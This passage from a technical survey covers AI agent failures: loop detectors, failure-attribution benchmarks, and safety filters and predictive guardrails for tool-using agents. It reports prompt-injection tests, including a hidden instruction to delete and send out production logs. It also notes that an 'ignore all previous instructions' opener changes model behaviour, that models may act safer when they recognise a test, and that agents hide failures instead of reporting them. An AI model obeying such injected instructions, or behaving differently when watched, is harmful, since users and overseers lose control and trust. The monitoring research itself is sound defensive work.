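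Backlund and Petersson doubt that memory limits caused the breakdowns. Across nine models, the day sales stopped had almost no correlation (0.17) with the day the context filled up, and Sonnet's sales stopped on average 51 days after its context was full. In a separate test, GPT-4o mini did worse with a larger memory. These results are evidence against the idea that a growing context confuses the model, but weaker evidence against forgetting. Once the context is full, each new message pushes out an old one, so an agent can keep losing information long afterward.

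All of these models are old, and newer ones may well break down less often. *AutoVend* (2026), a separate benchmark, has agents manage a network of machines that share a warehouse. Four of its five agents did worse than a program that controls inventory with fixed rules. So running a business over a long period is still difficult for some recent agents, although this result doesn't show whether they loop.

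### A calendar loop that breaks no rule

The calendar agent can loop without any false belief. Suppose the user has let it choose new times by itself, and it always deals with the clash in its latest listing. Bob and Ana's noon meeting clashes with the user's medical appointment, and a budget review is scheduled for 3 pm.

| Step | Action | Time of the meeting afterwards | Clashes with |
|---|---|---|---|
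| 1 | List events | Noon | Appointment |
| 2 | Move the meeting to 3 pm | 3 pm | Budget review |
| 3–4 | Email Bob, then Ana | 3 pm | Budget review |
| 5 | List events | 3 pm | Budget review |
| 6 | Move the meeting to noon | Noon | Appointment |
| 7–8 | Email Bob, then Ana | Noon | Appointment |
| 9 | List events | Noon | Appointment |

At step 9, the agent is back where it started. It sends the emails right after each move and mentions only the new time, so it follows both the notification and privacy rules. Each move also removes the clash the agent has just seen. After 40 steps, Bob has received ten messages and the meeting is still at noon.

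A very simple loop detector would raise an alarm when the agent makes the same call several times in a row and nothing changes. It would never catch this loop, because consecutive calls differ and each move changes the calendar. A better detector looks for returns to an earlier situation. Let aₜ be the call at step t, including its arguments, and sₜ the state of the calendar afterwards. The detector counts

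cₜ = the number of steps i among the last w, including t itself, with aᵢ = aₜ and sᵢ = sₜ

and raises an alarm when cₜ reaches a limit m.

With w = 20 and m = 3, the alarm goes off at step 17, when the agent lists the events for the third time with the meeting at noon. Bob has received four messages by then. With w = 10, the alarm never goes off, because these listings come eight steps apart and a ten-step window can hold at most two of them.

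The developer also has to decide what to include in the state. If it includes everyone's mailbox, the state never repeats, because each round adds new messages. Matching calls exactly can also miss repetition. Haiku repeated its demands to the supplier every day but kept changing the wording.

Bi, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing with Insights*, use a language model to get around this problem. Their method compares two neighbouring groups of k steps,

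A = (steps t − k to t − 1) and B = (steps t to t + k − 1)

and the model judges whether B repeats A in purpose, action and result without observable progress. With k = 8, it should recognise two rounds of the calendar loop even if the agent apologises differently in each email. The price is speed. In a sample of 20 runs, this check took about 85 seconds, longer than any of the other nine in their system, because the number of comparisons grows with the square of the number of candidate windows. The researchers inserted the loops in their own test data deliberately, so the data can't show how often loops occur naturally.

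### Waiting can look like looping

Suppose the agent emails Bob to ask whether 3 pm suits him and then checks for a reply every ten minutes, which programmers call *polling*. Each check is the same call, and nothing changes until Bob answers, so the detector with m = 3 raises an alarm 20 minutes after the first check, even though the agent is doing what the user would want.

The developer could exempt calls that only read information. The detector would still catch the calendar loop, but one step later, when the agent moves the meeting to 3 pm for the third time. However, it would miss an agent that rereads the same page all night, which can be expensive. It would also still flag an agent that sensibly retries an update while the calendar service is down.

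Recording what the agent is waiting for helps more. If it has asked Bob a question and he hasn't answered, it may find something new by checking the inbox again, but with no question outstanding it probably has no reason to keep checking. *Vending-Bench* includes a call that skips to the next day, which makes sense when a delivery is due. When Backlund and Petersson removed the daily fee, GPT-4o mini seemed to get stuck making this call day after day instead of working towards sales. The call is identical in both cases, and only the list of outstanding orders distinguishes them.

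A developer can also measure progress directly. To prove that a loop in an ordinary program will end, programmers look for a quantity that falls on every pass and can't fall forever. For the calendar agent, the number of clashes might work. It is one before the first move and still one after every later move, so a rule that stops the agent after three moves without a reduction would trigger at step 10. The monitor should let the emails about that move go out before it stops the agent, or Bob and Ana will have the wrong time. Polling never triggers this rule because it doesn't move anything.

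### How far the comparison with Tempe goes

Uber's software stopped using the woman's tracking history whenever it reclassified her. Compaction can similarly remove an instruction from an agent's context. The agent's next action may be reasonable given the text that remains, so the fault shows only when someone compares the action with what came earlier.

But the sensors kept detecting the woman, so software that stored her positions could have worked out her direction within a few frames. No later observation would have restored Yue's instruction to the agent's context, unless she repeated it or another program had kept a copy.

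The calendar loop also differs in that the agent's own moves create each new clash, whereas the software's changing labels had no effect on how the woman walked. An open-loop test, in which the agent's moves don't affect the listings it sees next, would probably miss the problem because the agent's response to each listing is sensible when taken separately.

Uber's remedy, changing its software to keep an object's history, doesn't transfer completely to agents either, because an agent's history can cause it to drift. The models that took over from GPT-4o mini had stayed on course by themselves but drifted after reading its record. Giving a monitor the full record is usually safe, but it is less clear whether the agent should read all of it, since removing the bad part may also remove the instruction.

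### When a check needs to know the purpose

The cases in this table need progressively more than the current step.

| Agent's behaviour | What a check needs |
|---|---|
| Deletes messages before the user approves | The instruction, and whether the user has approved |
| Buys the right stocks but keeps the wrong ones | The goal and the current holdings |
| Stocks the machine before the goods arrive | The delivery notices so far |
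| Moves a meeting back and forth | Earlier calls and calendar states |
| Keeps checking for a reply | Whether a question is outstanding |
| Moves a meeting back and forth at the attendees' request | The attendees' messages, and a judgement of whether the moves serve them |
| Fills up Fridays one meeting at a time | A judgement of what the user meant by "light" |

Ordinary code could handle the first five if a developer had anticipated them, but the last two are harder. Suppose Bob asks for 3 pm, Ana asks for noon, and Bob asks for 3 pm again. The calls and calendar states are the same as in the loop, so the detector raises the same alarm, but here the agent is following people's requests. A judge would have to read the messages to see the difference. It might still decide that the agent should stop and suggest a phone call, because even a justified series of moves can become a nuisance.

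The Friday meetings contain no repeated call or return to an earlier state. A program could easily enforce a developer's limit of three meetings, but the user might welcome a fourth in a busy week and resent a single one that lasts all afternoon. A language model could judge each case instead, but that would bring back the false alarms of trajectory judges. It may be simpler for the agent to ask the user how many Friday meetings would be too many before it accepts the third, and for a program to store the answer where compaction can't remove it.

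## Can a failed run be traced to one faulty step?

A failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) starts from a system's parts, so every failure in its table must belong to a row. When an agent fills the user's Fridays one meeting at a time, the analyst has no obvious row to assign the failure to. For other failures, she has to decide which step was at fault. Researchers call this *failure attribution*, and in systems of several cooperating agents it means identifying both the responsible agent and the step.

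### The decisive error step

Most later work uses a definition that Zhang, Yin and colleagues proposed in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025). Take a failed run and replace the action at step t with a correct one. Keep the steps before t as they were and let the later ones adjust. If the changed run succeeds, the error at t is decisive. A run can contain several such errors, and the *decisive error step* is the earliest:

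t* = the smallest t for which correcting step t turns failure into success

The result depends on how the steps after the correction adjust. Zhang and colleagues write that these steps adjust "to ensure correctness", which, taken literally, makes even a harmless first mistake decisive. Suppose the calendar agent misspells a search at step 2, repeats it correctly, and discloses the medical appointment at step 9. Correcting step 2 and then doing everything else right gives a successful run, even though the misspelling did not cause the disclosure. The alternative is to let the agent itself continue from the corrected step, but then the outcome depends partly on chance.

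### Testing a correction

One successful rerun may be luck, and one failed rerun may contain a new mistake. The analyst needs to compare two probabilities:

gain at t = P(success if step t is corrected) − P(success if step t stays as it was)

In both cases, the agent continues freely after step t. Suppose the true probabilities are 60% and 40%. With ten reruns of each version, the standard error of the difference is about 22 percentage points, which is larger than the 20-point gain. With 100 reruns of each, it is about 7 points, but testing every step of a 50-step run would then take 10,000 reruns.

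Many environments don't allow even one restart. Oh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training*, point out that an agent can't take back a sent email or a deleted file, which rules out repeated restarts. They score steps without restarts by comparing each action's probability under a model before and after reinforcement learning.

Most researchers therefore ask a person or a language model to imagine the correction. *DoVer* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) instead makes the correction. It divides a failed run into *trials*, each of which starts with a new plan, and guesses a faulty step in each trial. It then edits the plan or an instruction at that step and restarts the agents from there. With one multi-agent system, the edits turned 18% of failures into successes on one set of tasks and 28% on another. The edits confirmed or refuted 30% to 60% of the guesses and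 left the rest undecided. A success after an edit is good evidence for the guess only if the same restart without the edit would usually have failed.

Ma and colleagues also found that several different edits could each repair the same run.

### When either of two corrections would work

Suppose the developer has given the calendar agent a way to look up when people are free. The user asks it to move the noon meeting to a time that suits both Bob and Ana. Ana is busy at 3 pm, and everyone is free at 4 pm.

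| Step | What happens | Would correcting this step save the run? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The agent looks up when everyone is free | No error to correct |
| 2 | It misreads the result and suggests 3 pm, and the user agrees | Yes |
| 3 | It checks 3 pm for conflicts and learns that Ana is busy | No error to correct |
| 4 | It moves the meeting to 3 pm anyway | Yes |
| 5–6 | It emails Bob and Ana the new time | No error to correct |

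The agent would have suggested 4 pm if it had read the lookup properly at step 2. It would also have gone back to the user and suggested 4 pm if it had taken the conflict seriously at step 4. Both errors are decisive, so under the definition the faulty step is step 2, the earlier of the two.

But step 4 is the better place for a safeguard. Ordinary code can enforce the rule "never move a meeting to a time that the conflict check has rejected". The rule would also help if the user had proposed 3 pm, or if Ana had accepted another invitation after the lookup. A check at step 2 would have to read the list of free times more reliably than the agent did. A developer who wants to improve the agent's reading still needs to know about step 2, so the definition is more useful for repairing the agent than for preventing the failure. An FMEA that attributes the failure only to step 2 would give developers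 no reason to protect the calendar update.

The choice also depends on how often a correction must lead to success. Suppose the run succeeds 70% of the time after step 2 is corrected and 95% of the time after step 4 is corrected, because fewer steps remain that can go wrong. An analyst who calls an error decisive if correcting it usually works would name step 2, while one who requires a 90% success rate would name step 4.

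Sometimes correcting one step is not enough. If the agent had also emailed the wrong Bob, fixing only the time or only the address would still leave a failed run. Rafi, Kim and colleagues (2026) allow for this in *FALAT* by defining a *decisive step set*, the smallest group of steps that would produce the expected result if all were corrected. However, they mostly look for single steps, and they acknowledge that their method may be less precise when interacting errors cause a failure.

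Large tasks probably have many such failures. In *BankerToolBench* (Lau, Dücker and colleagues, 2026), agents produce the kind of spreadsheets and presentations that a junior investment banker would make, and most tasks have more than 100 grading criteria. The best of nine models failed nearly half of the criteria, and bankers judged none of its work ready for a client. Correcting one step would rarely fix that many faults, unless most of them came from one early mistake.

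### The Who&When benchmark

Zhang and colleagues built Who&When, a collection of 184 failures from 127 multi-agent systems, to test automatic attribution. An algorithm assembled most of these systems, and their 126 runs have at most ten steps each. The other 58 runs come from one hand-designed system and average 52 steps. Three experts spent 84 hours, or about 27 minutes per failure, labelling the responsible agent and the decisive error step.

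The researchers then gave GPT-4o the same job, using three search strategies. In *all-at-once*, the model reads the complete record and names an agent and a step. In *step-by-step*, it reads one more step at a time and stops at the first mistake it finds. In *binary search*, it decides which half of the record contains the mistake, then repeats this on the chosen half until one step remains.

The table averages the results over both kinds of run, with and without access to the correct answer to the task.

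| Strategy | Correct agent | Correct step |
|---|---|---|
| All at once | 53.5% | 8.7% |
| Binary search | 40.5% | 13.6% |
| Step by step | 32.1% | 14.2% |
| Random choice | 20.6% | 11.6% |

Identifying the agent responsible for a failure is easier than identifying the faulty step, because an agent usually acts several times in a run. Reading the whole run at once helped identify the agent but did worse than chance at identifying the step. In the longest runs, which had 93 to 130 steps, all three strategies almost never found the faulty step.

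The verdicts were more useful in aggregate. In the hand-designed system, each strategy identified the agent that caused the most failures overall, even though many individual verdicts were wrong. FMEA occurrence scores are also aggregates, so rough attributions may be enough to show which agent's row to examine first.

### Accuracy in 2026

Rafi and colleagues improved step accuracy by separating the source of an error from the steps that carry it forward. Their system first writes down how the task should be solved, without reading the agents' intermediate steps, because those may be consistent with one another and still wrong. It then marks suspicious steps and labels the links between them, such as whether a later step builds on an earlier one, corrects it or ignores it. A language model then judges whether correcting each remaining candidate would have saved the run.

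In October, Nguyen-Thanh, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?*, presented SOAP, which learns from failed runs without being told where they went wrong. An open-weight model reads the runs, and SOAP looks for patterns in the numbers the model computes internally at each step. Steps that fit a selected group of these patterns poorly get high error scores. But the steps after an error often look worse than the error itself, as when one wrong click leads to a string of failed attempts to get back. SOAP therefore passes some of the later scores back:

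final score of a step = its own score + γ × (average score of the later steps that draw on it)

The average gives more weight to later steps that draw more heavily on this one, as measured by the model's attention. The number γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much the later steps count. This correction raised accuracy from 39.2% to 47.6% in the short runs but added only about one point in the long ones, even though an error there can affect more steps. The method still relies on some step labels, because the researchers used those from a fifth of the runs to choose its settings.

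The newest general models do about as well with a plain prompt, according to *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026).

| Method | Correct step, algorithm-generated runs | Correct step, hand-crafted runs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, step by step (2025) | 20.4% | 7.9% |
| FALAT, best results | 46.0% | 29.1% |
| SOAP with Qwen3.5-9B | 47.6% | 34.5% |
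| GPT-5.6 Terra, plain prompt | 52.4% | 35.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, plain prompt | 46.0% | 39.3% |

The scores in the last four rows are too close to rank. SOAP's figures come from half of the runs, and the two plain prompts appear, from their percentages, to have been tested on sets of only 63 and 28 runs, so one hand-crafted run changes the score by 3.6 points. The improvement over GPT-4o is far too large to be sampling error, but the best tools miss the labelled step in about half of the short runs and three-fifths of the long ones.

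### Evidence that the tools are weak

Accuracy rose while the labels stayed the same, which is evidence that the older tools were weak. Small changes to the prompt also helped. When Ma and colleagues numbered the steps and added a reminder of the annotators' guidelines, GPT-4o's accuracy on hand-crafted runs rose from 6% to 24%.

A model may also contain information about the faulty step that its answer doesn't reveal. Zheng and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the internal numbers of small open-weight models. With a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, the classifier found the labelled step in 47.6% of the short runs, while the best prompt found it in 14.3%. However, only the classifier was trained on labelled examples. The labelled errors come on average at about the fourth of nine steps, so it may have gained some accuracy just by learning where errors tend to occur. When the researchers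 strengthened the connection between the parts of the model that attend to the faulty step and those that produce the answer, the model's own accuracy rose to 30.2%, which suggests that at least some of the information was usable.

When FALAT misses the faulty step, it usually isn't close. With one underlying model, it named the exact step in 29.1% of hand-crafted runs, came within one step in 32.5% and within five in 49.1%. Rafi and colleagues conclude that it typically finds the right neighbourhood, but a window of five steps on either side contains eleven steps, a third of the median hand-crafted run. Each step added to the window raised the score by about two points, roughly what blind guesses would add in runs of this length. When FALAT names a distant step, it may simply be wrong, or it may have found a different error in that part of the run.

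### Evidence that there is no single step

The annotators of Who&When were also each unsure about 15% to 30% of their own labels, and some disagreement remained after they voted on one another's uncertain cases. They discussed every remaining disagreement until they reached a consensus, but this process produces one label even if the failure had no single cause.

Ma and colleagues reviewed 29 of the failures again and found the labels uncertain in 14, for reasons that sometimes overlapped. In nine cases, the agents had made several separate attempts at the task, each with its own possible error. In seven, the reviewers found no clear error at the labelled step. In five, two agents shared the blame. For example, a supervising agent told another to click a control that didn't exist, and the second agent clicked something unrelated instead of reporting the problem.

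GPT-5 named the labelled step in 53% of the 15 clear cases and 7% of the uncertain ones. GPT-4o did so in 44% and 24%. The groups are small, and the reviewers had compared the models' answers with the labels, which may have influenced which cases they judged uncertain. If the split is sound, uncertain labels lower the scores considerably, but the models also missed about half of the clear cases.

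*Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) goes further and attributes most of the reported difficulty to benchmarks that allow only one answer. Its own benchmark accepts several. *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success* (2026) likewise labels every step that contributed to a failure.

Who&When Pro, a newer benchmark, tries to remove this uncertainty. As *ReCast* (2026) describes it, the developers inserted a single error into a successful run and kept the result only if the run then failed. This produced 12,326 failures. If a tool misses the inserted error, careless annotation can't be the reason. Yet *DeFA* (2026) notes that some of these runs still have more than one acceptable answer. For instance, an agent may have had a good chance to notice the inserted error and ignored it, so that later step could also be blamed. Runs that would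 otherwise have succeeded may also be easier to diagnose than ordinary failures, which can contain several unrelated mistakes.

### Failure as a process

In *Failure as a Process*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) studied 1,184 failed runs of coding agents, from 21 combinations of model and software framework. They marked three points in each run instead of one: the *decisive error*, which eventually determined the failure; *lock-in*, after which the agent never got back on course; and the first visible sign of trouble, if there was one. The median positions of these points were about steps 7, 12 and 16, and the median run length was 27 steps.

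One agent had to build a website inside an existing code repository. At step 2, its command to enter the repository failed without an error message, and the agent assumed it had worked. By step 6, it had settled on the wrong folder. It wrote every page there, and no sign of trouble appeared until step 23, when the version-control program reported that the folder was not a repository. Huo and colleagues contrast such silent failures with traditional programs, which raise an error at the point of failure.

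An analyst could attribute this failure to step 2, where it clearly began, but the agent could have saved the run by checking its location at any of the next few steps. Even a correction after lock-in might have worked, because lock-in describes what the agent did rather than what it could still have done.

The annotators in this study agreed well, with Cohen's kappa between 0.78 and 0.94 across the main labels. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect. This is the best evidence that many failures have an identifiable starting point, at least when one agent works on a task with a definite test of success. The agreement may be somewhat inflated because both annotators reviewed the same draft labels, which Claude Opus 4.6 wrote.

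Agents often had little time to recover after the decisive error. The median gap between that error and lock-in was one step, although it was three steps or more in 44% of failed runs. Errors did not always lead to failure, since 71% of successful runs also contained at least one. Before lock-in, agents responded to at least one sign of error in 92% of successful runs, compared with 37% of failed ones.

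Zhao and colleagues also tested whether a monitor could use the gap. Claude Sonnet 4.6 read each run up to a chosen point and judged whether the run was already locked in. It recognised at most 28.8% of locked-in runs and flagged fewer than 9% of failures before lock-in. Listing the task's requirements helped most when the agent had neglected one of them, raising detection of those failures from 3% to 22%. In the website example, a simpler safeguard would have been requiring the agent to confirm it was inside the repository before writing any files. A developer could add that rule without knowing which earlier step had sent the agent to the wrong folder.

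## Which closed-loop safety ideas carry over to agents

Engineers of closed-loop systems often design safeguards that depend only on the system's current state. A rule that makes an agent confirm its folder before it writes any files works the same way. Several of these engineers' methods might help with agents, but they rely on features of cars and robots, such as stable physics or a limited set of road situations, that an agent may lack.

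### Hazards as patterns over a sequence

The three-factor product that Salay and colleagues use for crashes also works for the calendar agent:

P(harm given scenario and pattern) × P(pattern given scenario) × P(scenario)

In the scenario, the agent has the title of a private event in its context and is about to email an attendee. The pattern is an email that discloses the title, and the harm occurs if the attendee reads it. For a harm that builds up, the pattern would cover more steps, such as an update, a missing email and no correction before the meeting starts. The product is as exact for agents as it is for cars.

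The scenario rate is the weak term. The table compares three versions of the agent, with invented figures.

| Version | Runs that reach the scenario | Leaks in the scenario | Leaks read | Harmful runs per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lists the whole day for every request | 20% | 1% | 90% | 180 |
| Lists titles only when it needs them | 2% | 1% | 90% | 18 |
| Newer model that consults the calendar more often | 50% | 0.5% | 90% | 225 |

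The newer model does the most harm because it reaches the scenario more often, even though it leaks half as often once there. A test that puts each version in the scenario and counts leaks would miss this difference and favour the newer model.

How often a car waits to turn left depends mostly on the route and the traffic, and much less on the car's detector. The detector can still affect which situations the car meets, since one that reports phantom obstacles makes the car brake in odd places. But a developer who replaces the detector can usually keep the old scenario rates, and Salay and colleagues list this kind of stability among the advantages of their method. Agents lack this stability, so the scenario rate has to be measured again when a developer replaces an agent's model.

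Car developers also have a good list of scenarios to start from. Najm, Smith and Yanagisawa (2007), in *Pre-Crash Scenario Typology for Crash Avoidance Research*, sorted about 5.9 million police-reported American crashes from 2004 into 37 scenarios, including "other". The 36 named ones give the 99.4% coverage that Salay and colleagues mention. The most common scenario, in which the vehicle ahead has stopped, accounts for 975,000 crashes, and the top five account for 45%.

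The coverage depends on the data and the grouping. *Statistics of Light-Vehicle Pre-Crash Scenarios Based on 2011–2015 National Crash Data* (Swanson, Foderaro and colleagues, 2019) arranges 36 scenarios into nine groups that cover 94% of fatal crashes but only 89% of all police-reported ones. Both typologies leave out the times a driver faced the same situation and didn't crash, so a developer still needs driving records to estimate the scenario rate.

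Agents have no comparable list. MAST, the taxonomy of multi-agent failures, counts failures in records that researchers collected, and these failures may differ greatly from the harm that occurs in ordinary use. A list would also go out of date whenever a developer gave the agent a new tool.

An analyst can make scenario rates less dependent on the model by defining scenarios through things the agent doesn't choose. For example, "the user asks to move a meeting on a day with a private event" depends on the user and the calendar, so its rate should stay roughly the same when the model changes. Whether the agent then loads the private event's title becomes part of the pattern. Because the pattern includes the agent's own choices, the analyst must use live runs to measure how often it occurs in the scenario. The scenario rate may still change over time, since people ask more of an agent they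 have come to trust.

### Simulated tools and search over runs

A developer can run the agent live without a real inbox by connecting it to a copy of the calendar and having another model write Bob's replies. In some ways this is easier than simulating traffic, because a copied database behaves much like the original, while simulated rain only roughly resembles what a sensor records on a wet road.

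A few simulated runs can miss a rare failure. If 1 run in 100 ends in a leak, ten runs will all look safe 90% of the time. A tester needs about 300 runs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one leak.

Lin, Suri and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Principled Framework for Agent Safety Measurement*, search for such runs instead of waiting for them to occur. Their program, BOA, uses the probabilities that a model assigns to possible continuations of its text. It builds a tree in which each branch adds a few tokens, executes any tool call that a branch completes, and continues from the result. After covering a variety of early branches, it concentrates on those that a judge model considers risky. It drops branches that are much less likely than a typical run of the same length, and summarises the rest in a score:

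safety score = (probability of the safe runs) / (probability of all runs within the limit)

Lin and colleagues tested four open-weight models, with 8 to 70 billion parameters, on 72 prompts. The usual test always takes the model's most likely token, so it produces one run per prompt. On the prompts where all four models passed this test, the best model's average safety score was only 0.88. The search took two to six minutes per prompt.

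It is less clear how a score of 0.88 relates to safety in ordinary use. Lin and colleagues define the score by probability but also describe it as the fraction of explored runs that the judge classifies as safe. An unweighted fraction would exaggerate the risk, because the search favours risky branches. A search guided by a judge also tends to find the runs that the judge misclassifies. On the other hand, many unsafe runs, each too unlikely to count, could add up to a substantial risk. The method is therefore better for finding unsafe runs than for estimating how often they occur.

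The search also assumes that a given tool call always returns the same result. That may hold for a test database but not for a person. In *From Refusal to Recovery* (Pandya, Bland et al., 2025), a language model advised a simulated driver, played by another language model. When the driver had no special instructions, 85% of trips ended safely at the goal, compared with 53% when it heeded only advice it found urgent. The success rate therefore depended greatly on how the researchers assumed the driver would behave, and testers of the calendar agent have to make the same kind of assumption about Bob.

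Unrealistic tests can also make an agent look safer than it is. Lin and colleagues took seven cases in which a tool's output contained hidden malicious instructions and removed an opening sentence that told the agent to ignore all previous instructions. The safety scores of all four models fell, for one model from 0.42 to 0.09. The sentence probably made the text look like attacks the models had learned to refuse. A model that recognises a whole scenario as a test might likewise behave better than it would in use, and more simulated runs of the same kind would not reveal the difference.

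Simulation helps least when a developer wants to know whether a fix would have prevented a particular failure. In OpenAI's replay test, the model did not always attempt the same misaligned action again. A developer can run the old and new versions many times and compare their failure rates, but she needs an environment she can restore to the same starting point each time, and she can't do that with a real mail server and the people who use it.

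### Keeping the agent where it can stay safe

A car travelling at 50 km/h towards a wall ten metres away hasn't crashed, but it can no longer stop in time. Control engineers therefore define a *safe set* of states from which some course of action can still avoid failure indefinitely. A *safety filter* overrides only those of the driver's actions that would take the car out of this set. *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains* (2026) describes content classifiers as coarse approximations of such sets, with no mechanism for keeping a conversation inside the set from turn to turn.

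Pandya and colleagues built a safety filter for agents. They first define a margin, which measures how far the world is from failure and becomes negative when failure occurs. The value of a state is then the best outcome that the agent can still secure:

V(state) = the highest, over all ways of acting, of the lowest margin from now on

The agent is in the safe set if V is zero or more.

In one test, an agent has to bring a shopping cart under a $50 budget before checkout and can remove at most five items. Suppose the items cost $25, $25, $20, $15, $15, $10, $5 and $5, and the agent removes the cheapest items first. Only the total at checkout matters, so V is the furthest under budget the agent can still finish.

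| Items removed so far | Cart total | Removals left | Lowest total still possible | V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $120 | 5 | $20 | $30 |
| $5 | $115 | 4 | $30 | $20 |
| $5, $5 | $110 | 3 | $40 | $10 |
| $5, $5, $10 | $100 | 2 | $50 | $0 |
| $5, $5, $10, $15 | $85 | 1 | $60 | −$10 |

Every removal lowers the total, so all of them would pass a check that only tests whether each step makes progress. The fourth removal makes failure unavoidable, one move before the agent runs out of removals. A filter would make the agent remove one of the $25 items at the fourth step instead. The filter also checks each step, but it uses a value that summarises all the possible futures.

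For a physical system, an engineer can often calculate V from equations of motion. Pandya and colleagues had no such equations for text, so they trained a small language model to learn V by trial and error in a simulator that reported real outcomes, such as collisions. Their state is an encoding of the agent's recent observations and actions. The model simultaneously learned when to intervene and what to do instead.

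In a simulated driving task with text descriptions of the road, the trained filter reached the goal safely in 77% of trials when it drove by itself. GPT-5 with minimal thinking, the best general model tested, did so in 40%, and a version with direct access to the car's true position did so in 85%. In the shopping task, the filter succeeded with seven of eight starting carts, compared with five for the same small model without the training. GPT-4o also succeeded with seven, and eight carts are too few to show which method is better.

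A further comparison supports looking ahead. Pandya and colleagues trained a second monitor to recognise whether the next action would cause an immediate failure. Even when they combined it with a recovery policy that drove well by itself, success improved little, because the monitor detected failures too late for recovery. However, their own filter recognised only 56% of the actions from which its recovery would later fail. It also needs a reliable simulator and a fixed definition of failure, which rules out many agent tasks.

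### What replaces physics

An alternative is to discard most of the text. In *Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents via Data-Driven Robust Reachability*, Baheri and Wei (2026) describe the agent's situation with a few true-or-false facts. The facts in their file-system test included whether the agent was in a protected directory and whether it had received confirmation. They use ordinary logs to estimate how each type of tool call changes these facts.

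The filter then calculates the risk by working backwards from the end of the task, assuming that the agent always makes the most dangerous choice the filter permits:

Vₖ(s) = the maximum, over the permitted actions a, of Σ P(s′ | s, a) × Vₖ₋₁(s′)

In this formula, Vₖ(s) is the chance of reaching irreversible harm within k steps from state s, so it should be low. The sum covers every possible next state s′.

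Suppose the calendar silently rejects 4% of updates, whichever agent makes them, and that a false announcement counts as irreversible harm. In ten steps, an agent allowed to email before checking could make five updates and announce each by email. Its risk of sending at least one false announcement is 1 − 0.96⁵, or about 18%. If the filter blocks each email until a new calendar listing confirms the update, the risk falls to zero.

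Because logs provide only estimates of P, Baheri and Wei calculate with the worst probabilities that the data can't rule out. An action that never appears in the logs counts as fully uncertain, so the filter blocks it where it could lead to harm. They also assume that the agent always heads for the most dangerous situation available, so they don't need to know the scenario rate. These worst-case assumptions mean the filter may block actions that a sensible agent would use safely.

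One test of a filter used a scripted agent and six versions of small open-weight models, for 150 runs each. In 39 of the 150, a hidden instruction told the agent to delete and send out production logs. Without the filter, zero to 85% of runs were unsafe, depending on the agent. With it, none of the 1,050 runs was unsafe. The largest model, with 7 billion parameters, completed its task equally often with and without the filter.

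This is a strong result, but the environment was small and artificial, and its builders already knew what could go wrong. The listed facts must be enough to predict what happens next. When Baheri and Wei left out the fact about confirmation, their statistical test detected the omission, but they note that such a test can never prove that a list is complete.

The guarantee also requires an action to have the same effect whichever agent takes it. This is roughly true of deleting a file but not of sending an email, because the agent's wording determines whether the email leaks anything. For the calendar agent, the filter could treat free text and a fixed template as different actions and forbid free text while a private title is in the context, but it would then be a blunt rule of the kind ordinary monitors already enforce.

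When an agent proposes a change such as a refund, *LEANGUARD* (2026) checks it against a formal policy, using the underlying system's records and the agent's earlier actions, without predicting any text. *BarrierSteer* (2026) instead steers a model's internal state towards a region that a classifier has learned to treat as safe. The paper says this gives no worst-case guarantee, partly because an internal state that seems safe can still lead to unsafe text.

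### Predictors made from language models

Several guardrails instead use a language model to predict an action's consequences. *SafeMCP* (2026) predicts the next state and withholds any tool that could cause irreversible harm in that state, which is close to enforcing a safe set. *SafePred* (2026) reports that such predictions help a guardrail detect long-term risks, although its results depend on the predictor's reasoning and the quality of the safety policy.

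*Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (Zhao, Liu et al., 2026) tested four agents in office-style digital workflows and simulated household tasks. When a predictor could block actions, all four agents scored 3 to 10 points higher out of 100 on following the rules of the digital workflows. In the household tasks, the share of runs with confirmed safe success rose from 20% to 33% for Gemini 3.7 Flash, fell from 28% to 21% for GLM-5.3-Flash and changed little for the other two. Blocking used about six times as many tokens in the digital workflows and three times as many in the household tasks.

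Merely offering predictions helped less. In the digital workflows, agents that asked for a prediction usually changed their action afterwards, but the change rarely improved safety.

Predictions also became less reliable beyond the first action, where several predictors missed many more risks even when their overall accuracy stayed stable. This is partly because a predictor has to predict what the agent will choose as well as what the tools will do. Physics is easier to predict, in part because a falling object doesn't make choices.

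Zhao and colleagues then replaced the predictions with other kinds of feedback. *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors* (Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues, 2022) separates the hazard a monitor removes, the hazard that remains and the useful work the monitor prevents. The table applies a simplified version of these measures to show how the feedback affected one agent, Qwen3.5-27B, in the digital workflows. All figures are in points out of 100, relative to the same agent without a predictor.

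| Feedback | Safety gained | Hazard left | Task completion lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary predictions | 8.3 | 14.9 | 1.2 |
| True result of each action, from a sandbox | 7.9 | 15.3 | 5.3 |
| Irrelevant text | 11.8 | 11.4 | 11.7 |
| Inverted predictions | 13.3 | 9.9 | 69.9 |

Trying each action in a sandbox first gave the agent accurate information about that action, but the agent was no safer than with ordinary predictions. Accurate information about one step can't prevent a violation several steps later. The inverted predictions produced the highest safety score, presumably because the agent accomplished so little. Ranking guardrails by safety score alone would therefore favour the one that made the agent nearly useless.

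### Stopping safely

Doing nothing is dangerous in a moving car, even though an agent that does nothing can seem perfectly safe. In one of Pandya and colleagues' driving tests, a guardrail that stopped the simulation had the lowest failure rate, but no more trips reached the goal than without it. They point out that a real car can't freeze just before a collision. It has to brake, steer or pull over, which takes time and space.

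Pausing is often easier for an agent. A draft email or an unanswered question can usually wait, and a calendar stays as it is while the agent does nothing. Baheri and Wei rely on this when they assume that the agent can hand control to a person at any moment and that doing so is safe unless irreversible harm has already occurred.

The calendar agent violates that assumption after it makes an update but before it sends the emails about it. So does an agent that has withdrawn money from one account but not yet deposited it in another. Whether stopping is safe depends on which actions the agent has already taken.

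| Agent stops after it has | What a person can still do | What may remain |
|---|---|---|
| Written a draft | Delete it | Nothing |
| Moved a meeting | Move it back | An attendee may have seen the new time |
| Sent an email | Send a correction | The recipient may have read the first one |
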